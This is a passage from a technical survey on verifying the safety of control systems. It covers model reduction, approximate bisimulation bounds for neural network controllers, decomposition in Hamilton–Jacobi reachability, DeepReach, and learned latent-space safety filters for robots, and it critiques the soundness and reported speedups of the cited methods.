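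Verifying the version with a million variables took 7.4 seconds. For the version with a billion, the paper reports two different times, 13 hours and about 30 hours. The method also verified a circuit model with 10,923 variables in 3.8 seconds, a task that had previously taken more than 24 hours.

Using so many variables also makes the model more accurate. The highest temperature at the centre was 0.0297 with only 1,000 grid points, more than three times the 0.0088 found with a billion. The coarse grid is a kind of reduced model, and a proof about it would need a bound on this error to apply to the block.

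Bak and colleagues check safety only at discrete time steps, and they compute to a chosen accuracy without guaranteed bounds on rounding errors. The shortcut also requires a linear system. When a neural network controls the system, doubling the starting state no longer doubles the output, so one simulation cannot represent a whole range of starting states.

### Shrinking the network with a worst-case bound

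When the controller is a neural network that takes the state as input, engineers can reduce the network without reducing the state's dimensions. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) defines reduced networks that behave exactly like the original, but finds that exact equivalence limits how much smaller they can be, so it also defines an approximate version.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, compute the largest difference between a large network *F* and a small one *f* over a box of inputs:

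*ε* = max over *x* of ‖*F*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖.

They place the two networks side by side, give both the same input, and add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. An ordinary verifier can then bound the merged network's output. Unlike a sampled discrepancy, the bound covers every input in the box.

The method was tested on 27 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The originals have six layers of 50 neurons each, and the smaller networks that replace them have two layers of 10. The smaller networks and their error bounds were enough to prove 18 of the originals safe. The method could not determine whether the other nine were safe, of which six are safe and three are unsafe.

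The method reduces total verification time by only about a fifth in Xiang and Shao's experiments, although they report a great reduction. Verifying all 27 original networks took 2,238 seconds, and verifying the small ones took 13. But the nine unresolved networks still need the original analysis, which accounts for 1,792 of the 2,238 seconds. Including the time needed to compute *ε*, which the paper does not report, would make the reduction smaller.

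That calculation also limits how far the method scales. The merged network contains every neuron of the large one, so if the large network is too big for the verifier, the merged one is too. Both networks must also take the same inputs, so the method can't compare an image-based controller with a student network that takes the state as input.

The method is more worthwhile in a closed loop, where one calculation of the error can be used for many control steps. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) applies it to a car that adjusts its speed to follow another, over 300 control steps. Replacing the controller's five layers of 20 neurons with two layers of 5 cut the time to compute the reachable sets from 12.4 seconds to 1.1 seconds.

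However, the published algorithm mistakenly enlarges the small network's outputs by only half the maximum difference between the two networks' outputs. The proof is sound only with the full difference. For example, if the large network always returned 1 and the small one always returned 0, enlarging by 0.5 would miss the true output. The error bound must also cover every input the controller could receive during the run.

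### Splitting a nonlinear system

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general method for nonlinear systems. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on if the controller acts as well as possible. If the value is positive, the controller can keep the system safe. The values are usually computed on a grid, and *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) puts the practical limit of this approach at five dimensions.

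Splitting the system into smaller ones, where possible, greatly reduces the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, a six-variable grid has 10¹² points, while two three-variable grids have 2 million in total. Whether the result is exact depends on how the smaller systems affect each other and on the safety requirement.

If two parts do not interact and have separate controls, analysing them separately loses nothing as long as each has its own safety limit. If they share an input, each part's reachable set can still be exact, but combining the sets may add impossible states. For example, if a gust *w* between −1 and 1 moves two drones sideways by the same distance, then *x* = *w* and *y* = *w*. Separate analysis correctly puts each drone between −1 and 1, but combining the two ranges allows *x* = 1 and *y* = −1, which cannot happen because the drones always move together. The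 combined ranges are enough to prove that neither drone goes beyond 1.2, but not that the drones keep the same distance from each other.

When one part affects another, a verifier can treat the influence as an unknown disturbance. Take two variables that follow

*x*′ = 0.5*x* + 0.1*y* and *y*′ = 0.5*y*,

where the prime marks the value at the next step. If *y* starts between −1 and 1, both variables shrink towards zero. A separate analysis of *x* that lets *y* take any value between −1 and 1 at every step can show only that *x* ends up within about 0.2 of zero. This is sound but conservative, and the weaker the coupling, the less precision it loses.

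Decomposition can also label unsafe states as safe when the parts share a control. For example, a drone might be able to avoid one aircraft only by turning left and another only by turning right. Each pair is safe when analysed separately, but the drone cannot turn both ways at once. Earlier work on several vehicles approximated the unsafe set by combining the unsafe sets for each pair, which leaves out states like this one. A sound analysis has to show that a single action protects against both aircraft.

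### DeepReach keeps the whole state

*DeepReach* (2020) trains a neural network to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi value from the full state and the time, which avoids both the grid and the split. Training penalises the network at sampled states wherever its output violates the equation that the true value satisfies. According to Geng and colleagues, this extends Hamilton–Jacobi analysis to systems with tens of state dimensions.

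With balanced truncation, the verifier solves a simpler problem and accounts for the difference between the reduced and original models. DeepReach keeps the original problem, including the three-way conflict between the drone and the two aircraft, but its solution may be wrong. If the network gives a state the value 0.05 and the true value is −0.02, the method classifies an unsafe state as safe.

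One remedy is to raise the threshold for counting a state as safe. Raising it from zero to 0.1 rules out the state in the example. Engineers can choose the threshold by simulating the learned controller from random states whose values exceed it and counting the failures. A higher threshold removes more of the network's mistakes but also discards more safe states.

Lin and Bansal's statistical check then bounds the share of the remaining states that could be unsafe. The bound cannot rule out a small unsafe region, but it applies to real positions and speeds, so anyone with the equations of motion can test it on new simulations.

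### Reachability in a learned latent space

For some tasks, nobody can write down the state or the equations of motion. If a robot must not spill a bag of sweets, for example, the state would have to describe every sweet. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a network to learn a smaller state from camera images.

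An encoder compresses each image, together with the previous latent state, into a new latent state *z*, a list of 544 numbers in one experiment. A second network *f* predicts the next latent state for each possible action. The image-generating world models used to verify controllers instead start from a known physical state and generate the corresponding image. A third network, trained on labelled examples, returns a margin *ℓ*(*z*) that is negative when the latent state represents a failure.

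The value of a latent state then satisfies

*V*(*z*) = min(*ℓ*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*z*, *a*))).

For example, suppose the current margin is 0.6 and the robot has two actions, which lead to latent states with values of −0.2 and 0.3. The better action gives 0.3, so the current value is 0.3. During operation, a safety filter lets the robot carry out its task while the value is well above zero and replaces the robot's action when the value gets too low.

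Even 544 numbers are far too many for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues learned an approximate value. They tested the filter in simulation and on a robot arm, in tasks that included not spilling the contents of a bag and not knocking over objects.

The physical robot can be unsafe even when the value is positive. Suppose an opaque cup may be full or empty. Its image is the same either way, so the encoder produces the same latent state unless earlier images showed someone filling it. The filter must then apply the same action in both cases, although tilting the cup causes a spill only if it is full. Solving the latent equation perfectly would not help, because *z* does not contain whether the cup is full. Errors in the predicted motion, the failure labels and the learned value can also make a dangerous state look safe.

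The latent model would need what Girard and Pappas call an approximate bisimulation with the real robot. Each physical state and its latent counterpart would have to agree on the safety margin to within *δ*, and keep agreeing after every action. Balanced truncation comes with such a bound because the full equations are known. A learned encoder is used without those equations, so there is no proven *δ* by which to enlarge the latent reachable set.

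Whereas the original filter learns a fixed set of failures, the filter in *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify new ones while the robot is running by supplying an image of a situation to avoid. It treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold. This removes the need to retrain for each new hazard, but it makes safety depend on how similarity is measured in the latent space. For example, an image of a cup that will fall off a table may closely resemble one of a cup that is a centimetre further from the edge and won't fall.

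Engineers can still test a latent filter without trusting its latent states, by running the physical robot from random starting conditions and counting the failures.
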